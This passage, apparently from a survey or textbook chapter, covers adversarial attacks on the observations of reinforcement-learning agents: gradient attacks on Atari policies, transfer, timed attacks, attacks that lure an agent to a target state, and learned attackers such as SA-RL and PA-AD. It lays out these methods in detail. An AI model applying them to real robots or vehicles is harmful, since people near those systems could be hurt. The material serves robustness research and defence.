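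Attacking a deep Q-network (DQN) requires one more change. A DQN outputs a Q-value for each action and always takes the action with the highest. Written as probabilities, this choice is 1 for one action and 0 for the others, and a tiny change to the screen almost never alters it, so the gradient of the loss is zero for almost every input. Huang and colleagues therefore pass the Q-values through a softmax, which gives probabilities that change smoothly. They use the softmax only to compute the perturbation, and the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value when it plays.

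Suppose the Q-values for moving up, staying still and moving down are 2.0, 1.9 and 1.0. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 6.69 and 2.72, which sum to 16.79, so the probabilities are 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16. The label is "up", and the loss is −log 0.44, or 0.82. Its derivative with respect to each Q-value is that action's probability, minus 1 for the labelled action, so the chain rule gives

∇ₓJ = −0.56 ∇ₓQ(up) + 0.40 ∇ₓQ(still) + 0.16 ∇ₓQ(down).

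A step along this gradient tends to lower the Q-value of moving up and raise the other two, with more weight on the higher one. The agent changes its action as soon as the gap of 0.1 closes. However, the loss doesn't account for how bad the new action is. Here the agent would probably switch to staying still, which has almost as high a Q-value as moving up.

### Three norm constraints

The networks in these experiments read the last four frames of the game, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. This gives d = 28,224 input values. Huang and colleagues compared three versions of FGSM, which limit the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms of the perturbation respectively. They set the ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits to ε√d and εd, the norms of a perturbation that changes every value by ε.

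| Constraint | Perturbation | Budget at ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε sign(∇ₓJ) | Each value changes by at most 0.001 |
| ℓ2 | ε√d ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₂ | Euclidean length of at most 0.168 |
| ℓ1 | Largest possible change to the most sensitive values, until the budget εd runs out | Changes sum to at most 28.2 |

With a budget of 28.2, the ℓ1 attacker could turn 28 black values white and leave the other 28,000 or so unchanged. In one example from Pong, the ℓ1 attack drew a false ball below the real one. The DQN had chosen a good action on the original frame, but on the altered one it missed the ball and lost the point. A person who saw two balls might hesitate too, so this example is weaker evidence of a flaw peculiar to neural networks than an invisible ℓ∞ change is. In *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019), an even smaller change, to a single pixel in Breakout, switched a policy's choice from right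 to left.

For a given ε, the ℓ1 attacks lowered the agents' scores the most, but the way the budgets were matched favors them. Any perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit is also within the ℓ2 limit, and any within the ℓ2 limit is also within the ℓ1 limit. For the two-dimensional gradient (−0.4, 0.6) used in earlier examples, the predicted rise in loss is 1.00ε under ℓ∞, 1.02ε under ℓ2 and 1.20ε under ℓ1. The differences can be much larger in a game where a few pixels, such as those around the ball, matter far more than the rest.

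### Results on four Atari games

Huang and colleagues attacked policies for Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the policies with DQN, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). The TRPO and A3C policies output action probabilities. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best. Some combinations, such as Seaquest with A3C, had only one policy that met this threshold. Each result is the average return over ten rollouts, or runs of the game.

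The attacks substantially reduced scores for every game and every algorithm. In many cases, an ℓ∞ perturbation with ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more. For comparison, GoogLeNet changed its label for a photograph at ε = 0.007. DQN policies were the most vulnerable, particularly to ℓ∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Huang and colleagues don't explain why. Some of the difference could come from variation between training runs, since they tested at most three policies for each pairing of game and algorithm.

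They also report no comparison with random noise, so their results alone can't show how much of the damage depends on the direction of the perturbation. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for agents in the Dreamer family, which learn an internal model of their environment and control simulated robots and other bodies from images. The benchmark averages each agent's performance over a range of perturbation sizes, with 1 meaning a perfect score at every size. On ten control tasks, the most robust of the four agents scored 0.82 under random noise and between 0.35 and 0.42 under five kinds of gradient attack, so the direction accounts for most of the damage, as it does with image classifiers.

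### Perturbations computed on another policy

There was some reason to expect black-box attacks to fail on policies. Image classifiers that learn the same task usually train on the same images, but a reinforcement-learning agent gathers its own data as it plays. Its starting weights and training algorithm affect which screens it sees, so two agents that play equally well might rely on quite different features.

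Huang and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker, both with access to the game. The first knows the target's training algorithm, settings and network design but not its random starting weights, so it trains its own policy in the same way and computes the perturbations on that policy. The second doesn't know the algorithm either and uses a policy trained with a different algorithm. The researchers tried every pairing of the policies they had kept.

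Attacks were weaker the less the attacker knew. Perturbations computed on another policy trained with the same algorithm did less damage than white-box ones, and those computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm did less still. But for most games, even attacks across algorithms lowered scores significantly, especially at larger values of ε. ℓ1 attacks weakened the least, and for most combinations of game and algorithm they were nearly as effective across algorithms as with full access to the target. This is probably because every Pong policy has to track the ball, so a false ball misleads them all, whereas the effect of thousands of tiny changes depends more on the details of one network.

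All three algorithms in these tests trained the same network architecture on the same preprocessed frames, so the results don't show whether perturbations transfer between policies with different designs. Zhang, Tan and colleagues came closer to testing this, using four agents that share a general structure but learn their internal representations differently. On a task of reaching for a target, transfer depended heavily on which agent the perturbations were computed on. Perturbations from one agent left the other three about 76% short of a perfect score on average, while those from another left them about 55% short. These figures include any points the agents would have lost without an attack. They also average over perturbations of up to 0.16, which is 160 times the size that often halved scores on Atari. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, also reports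 significant transfer between algorithms.

An attacker without the target's weights can train a surrogate on recorded data instead of training a policy from scratch. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the attacker records the Q-values that the target outputs for a series of observations, trains a surrogate to reproduce them, and runs a white-box attack on the surrogate. The attack in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) doesn't query the target. It builds its surrogate from recordings of the task done safely, which can come from a different controller.

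### A change smaller than one brightness level

An 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039. Rounding to the nearest level erases any change smaller than half a step, or about 0.002, so re-encoding a frame perturbed by 0.001 gives back the original. Huang and colleagues point this out to show that the altered frames are indistinguishable from the originals, but the rounding also restricts who could carry out the attack. The attacker has to change the numbers after the program has converted the frame to decimals and before the network reads them, so access to an 8-bit video feed alone would not be enough.

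The formula also perturbs all four frames in the input at once. The agent has already received three of them, so an attacker who controls only the incoming frame can't change those.

An attacker may be able to get around the rounding. An Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels, so nearly five screen pixels contribute to each input value after shrinking. If the program averages them and keeps the fractions, raising one of the five by one level raises the input by about 0.0008. Huang and colleagues did not test this.

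Rounding to the nearest word erases small steps, as rounding to the nearest brightness level does, but the two differ when ε is larger. A pixel's next brightness level is always 1/255 away in whichever direction the gradient points, and each pixel can move independently. An FGSM step of 1/255 from an 8-bit image therefore lands exactly on another 8-bit image, except at pixels that are already fully black or white. The nearest other word, by contrast, may be far away and in a direction that hardly raises the loss.

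Changing each pixel by at most one brightness level is enough to defeat an undefended DQN. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked agents trained without a defence, using ten steps of PGD with ε = 1/255. The score in Pong fell from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest. In Freeway it fell from 34.0 to 0, and in BankHeist from 1,308 to 56. Eight-bit encoding can block the smallest perturbations in the 2017 experiments, but it doesn't protect the agent from perturbations four times as large, which are still too small to see.

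Work on image classifiers supports this. According to *Walking on the Edge* (2019), rounding to whole brightness levels makes almost no difference to attacks with large perturbations. But it can undo the smallest ones, which stop just past the decision boundary, by moving the image back across it. *DMS* (2024) proposes using the gradient to decide which way to round. A pixel value of 100.25 would become 101 instead of 100 if the gradient indicates that a brighter pixel helps the attack. Rounding a perturbation of 0.001 this way would make each change almost four times as large, so the result would be a stronger attack than the original.

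### Joint angles and velocities

Policies for simulated robots often take as input a short list of measurements, such as joint angles and velocities, instead of an image. Their actions are usually continuous, such as the force to apply at each joint, so there is no fixed list of actions from which an attack can take the most probable one as the label.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe several losses for this case. The simplest measures how far the action moves. If a policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and fixed covariance Σ, the attack looks for a false observation ŝ, within ε of the true one, that maximises

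(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ)).

The gradient of this loss is zero at the true observation, as in virtual adversarial training, so the attack adds random noise to its gradient steps. The loss also treats action changes of the same size as equally harmful.

An attack can account for the harm it causes if it has a critic, a network that estimates Q-values. It minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)), the value of taking the action that the false observation ŝ provokes while the robot is really in state s. An earlier version evaluated Q at ŝ instead of s, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that using s was more successful. Some algorithms, such as PPO, learn only V(s), an estimate of how good a state is. Minimising V(ŝ) finds an observation that looks bad but may not make the robot act badly. The group's strongest single attack, Robust Sarsa, avoids this problem by training a new critic on recordings of the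 policy in action. A penalty during training keeps the critic's estimates from changing sharply when the action changes slightly.

The table shows average returns for PPO policies that make simulated bodies walk or hop. The limit ε applies to each measurement after normalisation.

| Body | Inputs | ε | No attack | Random noise | Lowest V | Largest change of action | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
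| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

On Walker2d, two of the gradient attacks did no more damage than random noise, so testing with only those would have made the policy look robust. The Robust Sarsa attack cut the policy's return by 80%. The choice of loss matters much more here than in Atari games, where a loss based on the policy's own preferred action works well enough.

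The best loss for an attack also differs between agents. Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested five attacks on 80 pairings of agent and task. The attack that lowers V was the most damaging on 32 pairings, more than any other attack. Their agents compute V and the action from the same internal state, so a perturbation that lowers V probably also distorts the information the policy uses to choose an action.

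### Do fewer inputs make a policy harder to attack?

The εmn arithmetic for linear models implies that a policy that reads 11 measurements should be much harder to attack than one that reads 28,224 pixel values. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) offers some support, though it studies a different kind of attack, in which an opponent in a simulated wrestling match moves its body in ways that confuse the victim. The opponent won far less often when the victim observed 15 of the opponent's joint positions than when it observed 24. But the contestants were four-legged "ants" in the first case and humanoids in the second, so the difference may instead be because ants are harder to knock over.

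Other comparisons don't fit the prediction. Humanoid has 34 times as many inputs as Hopper, but at the same ε, Robust Sarsa reduced Hopper's return by 75% and Humanoid's by 80%. The return of a pole-balancing policy with only four inputs fell from 1,000 to 92, although that policy was trained with another algorithm and attacked with a larger ε of 0.3.

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested policies for LunarLander, which has 8 inputs, and for Highway, a driving task with 25. They averaged each policy's return over values of ε up to 0.05 and divided the average by its return without an attack. On LunarLander, a DQN kept 79% of its return under FGSM and 85% under PGD. A policy trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions, kept 97% under FGSM and 59% under PGD. On Highway, every policy kept at least 97% under both attacks.

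The task with fewer inputs was therefore easier to attack, probably because a lander that fires the wrong engine can crash within seconds, while a car on an open road can often continue safely after an odd decision. Some of Highway's apparent robustness may also come from a policy that does the same thing regardless of its inputs, since one policy kept exactly 100.0% under every attack and under the other input distortions that Mohan and colleagues tried.

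Their PGD is also weaker than usual. It takes ten steps of ε/10, so a measurement changes by the full ε only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. This may be why FGSM did more damage than PGD to the DQN on LunarLander.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the number of inputs, because the body, the task and the meaning of ε also change. A limit of 0.05 on an angle isn't comparable to 0.05 on a velocity or a pixel's brightness. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* applies its limit to raw measurements, so it sets a separate limit for each environment. The evidence does show that having few inputs doesn't by itself protect a policy.

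### Observations that come in steps

Rounding can protect a policy if the steps are much coarser than 8-bit brightness. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen et al., 2024) rounds each input to one of a few values learned from the agent's experience and trains the agent on the rounded inputs. With four values per pixel, a DQN trained this way for Freeway scored 32.9 under PGD at 3/255, while an ordinary DQN scored 0. Without an attack, both scored about 34. Most pixels are probably too far from a rounding boundary for a change of 3/255 to alter their rounded value. But at 10/255, the rounded policy for Pong scored −20.3, almost the worst possible score.

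Rounding also helped policies that take measurements as input. On Walker2d, with each input rounded to one of eight values, performance on a 100-point scale rose from 42.1 to 65.4 under the attack that maximises the change in action, but only from 40.4 to 50.9 under the attack that lowers the Q-value.

Mohan and colleagues found the opposite on LunarLander. Rounding each input to 4 bits, or 16 levels, cut the DQN's performance under FGSM from 79% to 55% and the SAC policy's from 97% to 39%, so the rounding did more harm than the attack. Luu and colleagues also used 16 values for some of their tasks, so the number of levels can't fully explain the difference. Their agents learned with rounded inputs, whereas the LunarLander policies learned with precise inputs and received rounded ones only after training.

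The gains may also be smaller against a better attack. Luu and colleagues see an advantage in attackers being unable to differentiate through the rounding, but they don't say whether their PGD attack used straight-through gradients. Attacks using such gradients defeated similar rounding in medical image tokenizers. Zhang, Tan and colleagues saw a related effect with JPEG compression and median filtering, which restored part of the agents' performance until the attacker accounted for them.

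Some observations are discrete from the start. In a grid world, where the agent sees only which cell it occupies, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) shows that reporting a neighbouring cell instead can keep the agent from ever reaching its goal. An attacker can try all four neighbours, so it doesn't need a gradient. FGSM can also work on whole-number inputs without rounding, since whole numbers, like brightness levels but unlike words, have neighbours on either side. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022) uses a whole number for ε, so that each input moves up or down by whole units, and includes a version that changes only one input.

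Vision-language-action models are robot policies that read a camera image and a written instruction and output movements. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) attacks the image by optimising a patch in a fixed part of it, for instance on the robot's own arm. It uses gradient ascent on the squared distance between the correct action and the model's output. Attacking the instruction is harder because the attacker has to search for tokens, as with LLaVA.

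This suggests that an agent would be harder to attack through text than through pixels, but we can't tell from the robot policy, because image and text perturbations have no common unit and the two inputs serve different purposes. A better test would be to train separate agents to play the same game from its screen, a list of numbers, or a written description, then compare how much return each loses to an attacker with the same amount of compute. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

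## From one wrong action to lost reward

Changing an agent's action doesn't necessarily reduce its reward. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) found that the six actions available in Pong have only three distinct effects: moving the paddle up, moving it down and doing nothing. A perturbation can therefore switch the agent to a different action with the same effect.

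Even a real change of action may cost very little. Suppose an agent's three actions have Q-values of 10, 9.8 and 2. Switching from the first to the second costs 0.2 in expected reward, while switching to the third costs 8. A softmax turns these values into probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.0002, so the loss that Huang and colleagues used has the gradient

∇ₓJ = −0.45 ∇ₓQ₁ + 0.45 ∇ₓQ₂ + 0.0002 ∇ₓQ₃.

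A step along this gradient tends to lower the first Q-value and raise the second, while the third has almost no effect on the step. FGSM therefore produces the easiest change of action, which in this case is also the least harmful.

These are the losses if the agent plays well after its mistake. If the attacker keeps interfering, the losses add up. The loss at each step is the Q-value of the agent's preferred action minus the Q-value of the action it takes under attack. An action's Q-value is the immediate reward plus the value of the state that follows, so if we ignore discounting and assume the Q-values are accurate, the agent's total loss over an episode is the sum of these losses along the path it follows under attack. Fifty changed actions that each lose 0.2 reduce the total reward by 10. But if the agent passes mostly through states where all the actions are about equally good, even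 an attack that changes every action does little harm.

### Aiming for the worst action

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, designed a loss that takes the cost into account. They define an attack as a perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take its worst action, meaning the one with the lowest Q-value. If a_w is that action, the attacker reduces

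J = −log π(a_w | x).

In the example, the attack steps along ∇ₓQ₃ − 0.55 ∇ₓQ₁ − 0.45 ∇ₓQ₂ to raise the third Q-value and lower the other two. It uses only the gradient's direction, then searches along it.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss and scale it to length 1.
2. Draw several random step sizes, and move the observation against the gradient by each of them.
3. Find the action that the agent would take on each of these false observations.
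4. Look up the Q-value of that action in the true state, and keep the false observation that leads to the lowest one.

They compared this attack with three others. One adds random noise to the observation several times and uses the same check on Q-values to choose among the results. Another takes several gradient steps and uses the final observation without checking it. The third is FGSM as Huang and colleagues applied it. The tests used agents that balance a pole on a cart or drive an underpowered car up a hill, with a limit on the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation. The gradient attack with the check did the most damage, followed by random noise with the check, then the two gradient methods without it. The paper shows these results only as curves.

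This ranking suggests that the check matters more than the new loss, which Pattanaik and colleagues present as the reason for the improvement. The pole-balancing task has only two actions, so making the better one less likely is the same as making the worse one more likely. The gradients of the two losses therefore lie along the same line, so the new loss can hardly explain an advantage over FGSM.

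Aiming for the worst action can also fail when ε is small. Suppose the attacker can move each Q-value in the example by at most 1. The attacker can then make the second action look better than the first, which reduces the agent's expected return by 0.2. An attacker who aims for the third action can at best change the Q-values to 9, 8.8 and 3, so the agent still takes its preferred action.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) compared the two losses on DQN agents in seven Atari games, with ε between 0.0002 and 0.001. Aiming for the worst action did less damage than discouraging the best one in six of the seven games. Aiming for the worst action is only useful if the perturbation is large enough to make the agent choose that action. In Boxing, for example, the agent's average score fell from 96 to 88 when the attack aimed for the worst action and to 53 when it discouraged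 the best. In RoadRunner, the exception, the score fell from 46,278 to 5,765 when the attack aimed for the worst action and to 17,012 when it discouraged the best.

### Choosing when to attack

If a wrong action loses much reward in only some states, an attacker can leave the other frames unchanged. Kos and Song tested this on an A3C agent that played Pong from frames of 42 × 42 pixels. They first compared FGSM with random noise applied to every frame. Noise that brightened each pixel by up to 0.02 had little effect. The agent's score fell severely only when the noise went up to 0.05, whereas FGSM succeeded with ε = 0.001.

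They then kept ε at 0.001 and varied the timing. Perturbing only every tenth frame was not very effective, presumably because the agent had nine clean frames in which to correct each mistake. But when they computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the nine frames in between, the attack worked as well as when they computed a new one for every frame. Successive frames are evidently similar enough for one perturbation to work on several of them, so the attacker needs to compute far fewer gradients.

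An A3C agent also estimates the value of its current state. In Pong, this estimate rises when the agent is about to score. Kos and Song's third method perturbed a frame only when the estimate for the original frame was above 1.4. It did much more damage than the method that perturbed every tenth frame, and since the two made similar numbers of perturbations per episode (about 120 and 125), the difference came from their timing.

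A high value doesn't always mean that the next action matters, though. If an agent is certain to score whatever it does, its state has a high value and an attack there achieves nothing. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead measured how strongly the agent prefers one action over another:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s).

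They attack only when c is above a threshold. For a DQN, they first pass the Q-values through a softmax. The table shows c for three sets of Q-values.

| Q-values | Probabilities | c | Cost of the worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.9, 9.8 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| 10, 9.8, 2 | 0.55, 0.45, 0.0002 | 0.55 | 8 |
| 10, 2, 2 | 0.999, 0.0003, 0.0003 | 0.999 | 8 |

The measure is correctly low in the state where little is at stake. In both of the other states, the worst action reduces the reward by 8, but the measure differs greatly between them because a good second action takes probability away from the first. An A3C agent's probabilities are also only an indirect guide to the lost reward, since a policy can learn to prefer an action strongly even if the alternatives are only slightly worse.

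Lin and colleagues used a stronger optimiser than FGSM to push the agent towards its least preferred action. They tested DQN and A3C agents on five Atari games. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. In one game of Pong, a perturbation at step 84, when the ball was near the paddle, made the agent move down instead of up and lose the point. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far away, did not affect the score.

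The 25% figure is an average over games and agents, and the threshold is a simple heuristic. An episode of L steps has 2ᴸ possible sets of steps to attack, so smaller sets could do as much damage.

### Luring an agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues also designed an attack that leads an agent to a particular state, such as a self-driving car hitting an obstacle. This requires a sequence of wrong actions that work together. The attacker trains a network on recorded play to predict future frames from a series of actions, then proceeds as follows.

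1. Sample 2,000 sequences of actions, and predict the frame that each would lead to.
2. Keep the 400 sequences whose final frames are closest to the target, sample new sequences that resemble them, and repeat.
3. Perturb the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence.
4. Observe the state that follows, and plan again from there.

Planning again after every step lets the attacker recover if a perturbation fails. In three of the five games, the attack reached targets up to 40 steps away more than 70% of the time. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predicted frames were less accurate.

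Lin and colleagues generated the targets by taking random actions from a saved point in the game and using the state they reached. This avoids bias in the choice of targets, but it also means the targets were not selected for being harmful or hard to reach. The success rate therefore measures control over the agent, and is weak evidence of how much reward such an attacker could take away. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a later attack with a broader aim, which manipulates observations to make an agent follow a whole policy the attacker chose.

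Pattanaik and colleagues object that the attacker doesn't need a model to predict frames, because a trained agent's value function already contains information about the worst sequence of actions. Their argument holds for a single mistake. But a Q-value estimates future reward if nobody interferes afterwards, so the action with the lowest Q-value isn't necessarily the first step of the most harmful sequence.

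### The attacker's own reinforcement-learning problem

Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe the most harmful sequence precisely, using a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The adversarial version adds a set B(s) of false observations that the attacker may show the agent when the true state is s. The agent chooses its action based on the false observation, but the next state and the reward still depend on the true state.

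Suppose the agent's policy π is fixed. The attacker then faces an ordinary Markov decision process of their own. Their "action" is the choice of a false observation ŝ, and their reward is the agent's reward with its sign reversed. The agent is simply part of the environment. If Ṽ(s) is the agent's expected return from state s under the most harmful attack, then

Ṽ(s) = min Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)],

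where the minimum is over all ŝ in B(s).

Unlike the attacks on single frames, this equation has Ṽ on the right-hand side, so the attacker takes account of what they will be able to do in the next state. If the agent's ordinary value function V replaced Ṽ, the equation would describe an attacker who interferes once and then leaves the agent alone, which is the assumption behind the check that Pattanaik and colleagues use.

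Standard results on Markov decision processes now apply to the attacker, so there is a most harmful attack that needs no randomness and depends only on the current state. In a small environment, one can compute it exactly by starting from any guess at Ṽ and applying the equation repeatedly. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a similar result for an attacker who can intervene more than once per time step.

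A three-state example shows how much an agent can lose. Without an attack, the best policy takes one action in the first state and the other in the remaining two. It earns a reward of 1 at every step, for a return of 100 when γ = 0.99. An attacker who can report any state as any other can make the agent take the wrong action every time, which reduces its return to 0. An agent that chose its actions at random would earn 50 whether or not anyone attacked it. An agent that always took the action that is right in the last two states would earn 100 starting from either of them and 0 from the first. Zhang, Chen and colleagues use this example to prove that, under attack, there may be no policy that is best from every state.

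This example has no neural network, so the loss can't come from an error in processing an image. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* also distinguishes a flaw in how a network processes its input from a weakness in the policy itself. In its grid world, false reports of the agent's position defeated a policy that had been calculated exactly.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the damage. The limit is proportional to the largest shift in action probabilities that a permitted perturbation can cause in any state, measured from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete switch. If no reward exceeds 1 in size, one multiplies this shift by

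2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²].

The factor is 19,802 when γ = 0.99. The agent in the example can lose at most 100, so the limit is useful only if permitted perturbations shift the probabilities by less than about half a percent. The factor is this large because it grows roughly with the square of 1/(1 − γ), the number of future steps that matter to the agent. The theorem therefore allows for severe compounding, but it doesn't show that it happens in a typical task.

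### Why the best step now can be the wrong one

Suppose an agent has three actions at a fork, worth 10, 9.8 and 9 in total reward if nobody interferes again. The action worth 9 leads to open ground, where later mistakes lose no reward. The action worth 9.8 leads along a ledge, where one more wrong action reduces the reward by 8. An attacker who considers only the current step makes the agent take the action worth 9, so the agent loses 1. An attacker who plans ahead makes it take the action worth 9.8 and then attacks again on the ledge, so the agent loses 8.2. FGSM might also send the agent onto the ledge, but only because that change of action is the easiest to cause.

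Sun and colleagues call attacks that ignore later steps "myopic". They sort existing myopic attacks into four types and prove that each type can fail to find the most harmful attack in some environments. A policy's gradient shows how its action probabilities depend on the input, but not where each action leads. The gradient of a Q-value does include that information, but only for the case where the agent is not attacked again.

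Exact planning isn't practical for a walking robot or a video game because they have too many states. The attacker can instead train a second agent to attack the first, using the same algorithms that trained the first. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* takes this approach, with a method that Sun and colleagues call SA-RL.

1. The attacker's network reads the true state and outputs a perturbation.
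2. The program clips each coordinate of the perturbation to at most ε and adds it to the observation.
3. The agent acts on the false observation, and the environment returns a reward r and the next state.
4. The attacker records −r as its own reward.
5. After a batch of such steps, a standard algorithm such as PPO updates the attacker's network.

This method doesn't use the agent's gradient, and the attacker only has to run the agent and see the rewards. However, it requires a full reinforcement-learning run for each agent under attack, whereas FGSM needs one gradient per frame and no training.

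### Letting the gradient do part of the work

SA-RL has to learn a separate number for every input coordinate. This is manageable for a robot with 17 measurements but hard for a screen with thousands of pixels. Sun and colleagues' method, PA-AD, therefore splits the task in two. A network called the director learns what to make the agent do, and a gradient attack called the actor finds the perturbation that makes the agent do it.

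For an agent that always takes its preferred action, the director picks a target action â from the game's list. The actor then looks for a permitted observation s̃ that maximises

π(â | s̃) − max π(a | s̃),

where the maximum is over all the other actions. This is an ordinary targeted attack, as on an image classifier. If the agent chooses its actions at random from a set of probabilities, the director picks a direction in which to shift them, and the actor shifts them as far as it can. The director in an Atari game thus chooses among at most 18 actions instead of producing an image.

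Sun and colleagues prove that the best director yields the most harmful attack possible if the actor solves its part exactly. In practice, the actor searches only approximately and the director learns from a limited number of episodes, so the proof doesn't guarantee that any attack in their experiments is the most harmful possible.

The table shows average scores for DQN agents. "Momentum" means that each gradient step carries over part of the previous one. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL and PA-AD for the same number of steps.

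| Game | No attack | Discourage best action | Same, with momentum | Aim for worst action | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 53 | 52 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 21 | −10 | −14 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 34 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 1,623 | 819 | 775 | 938 | 1,693 | 256 |
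| Tutankham | 227 | 30 | 26 | 88 | 202 | 0 |

SA-RL did barely more damage than random noise, although in principle it can learn the most harmful attack. The simple gradient methods did far more damage without planning. PA-AD did the most damage in every game. Its lead was large in Boxing and Alien, but in Seaquest the attack with momentum did almost as much damage.

The value of ε ranged from 0.0002 in Pong to 0.001 in Boxing. Rounding to 8-bit brightness levels would erase changes this small, as it would in Huang and colleagues' experiments with ε = 0.001.

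SA-RL works much better on simulated bodies, whose policies take a few dozen measurements as input. The next table shows average returns for PPO policies. The Hopper and Walker2d figures come from later runs and differ somewhat from those given earlier.

| Body | Inputs | ε | No attack | Random noise | Largest change of action | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
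| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Robust Sarsa, the strongest of the attacks that treat each step separately, makes Ant and HalfCheetah stop moving. The learned attackers make them run backwards, which earns a negative return. Running backwards takes a coordinated series of wrong movements, so an attack that only prevents good actions would have trouble causing it.

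Sun and colleagues claim in their abstract that PA-AD "universally outperforms" earlier attacks, but SA-RL did more damage to HalfCheetah, by a margin about as large as the variation between episodes. PA-AD's advantage was clearest on Ant, which has the most inputs. PA-AD needs the agent's weights, so SA-RL remains the better choice for an attacker who can run a small policy but can't compute its gradient. Trying many settings makes Robust Sarsa and SA-RL more effective, and the published figures for both are the lowest returns from attackers trained this way.

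*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) likewise says that splitting the attack into a learned direction and a numerical search made it practical to attack high-dimensional inputs such as Atari screens. It adds that other recent work on attacks has focused on making them efficient or hard to notice. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a 2024 attack that learns to deceive the agent with "illusory" observations.

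### Forgiving states and determined attackers

There is good evidence that agents recover from most wrong actions. Perturbing every tenth frame hardly harmed the Pong agent, and Lin and colleagues found that attacking a quarter of the steps was as effective as attacking all of them. The driving policies that Mohan and colleagues tested in 2026 also lost very little under FGSM and PGD.

But all of these attacks chose each perturbation without regard to later steps. They show that mistakes chosen for their immediate effect can do little harm to the return, but not that this holds for mistakes in general. On Walker2d, the attack that changes the action most did little more damage than random noise, while PA-AD cut the return by 82% with the same ε.

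Compounding errors may not explain all the damage. Sun and colleagues also found that reinforcement-learning policies can be more vulnerable than image classifiers in general, and they attribute this to differences in the losses and network designs, which are separate from what happens after a wrong action. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* cites 2023 work by Korkmaz in which some Atari agents trained to resist attack remained sensitive to perturbations along directions that don't depend on the policy. An attacker who knows such a direction may not need a plan or the agent's weights.

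The experiments with learned attackers also allow a perturbation at every step, while the experiments on timing use attacks that don't plan. A planning attacker with a limited number of perturbations might need far fewer than a quarter of the steps, especially in a game where one mistake can't be undone. Testing this would take only a small change to SA-RL or PA-AD, which is to add a penalty to the attacker's reward for each frame it alters, so that it learns when to attack.

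## Training policies against perturbed observations

Adversarial training suits image classifiers because their data stay fixed. An engineer can perturb a photograph, keep its label and train on the result, and the network's answer does not affect which photograph comes next. A reinforcement-learning agent, however, gathers its own data by acting. Perturbing its observations during training leads it to take worse actions and reach worse states, so it may never see the parts of the task where most of the reward lies. It also has no dependable labels, because it has to learn which actions are right from the same perturbed experience.

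### Attacks that stop an agent learning

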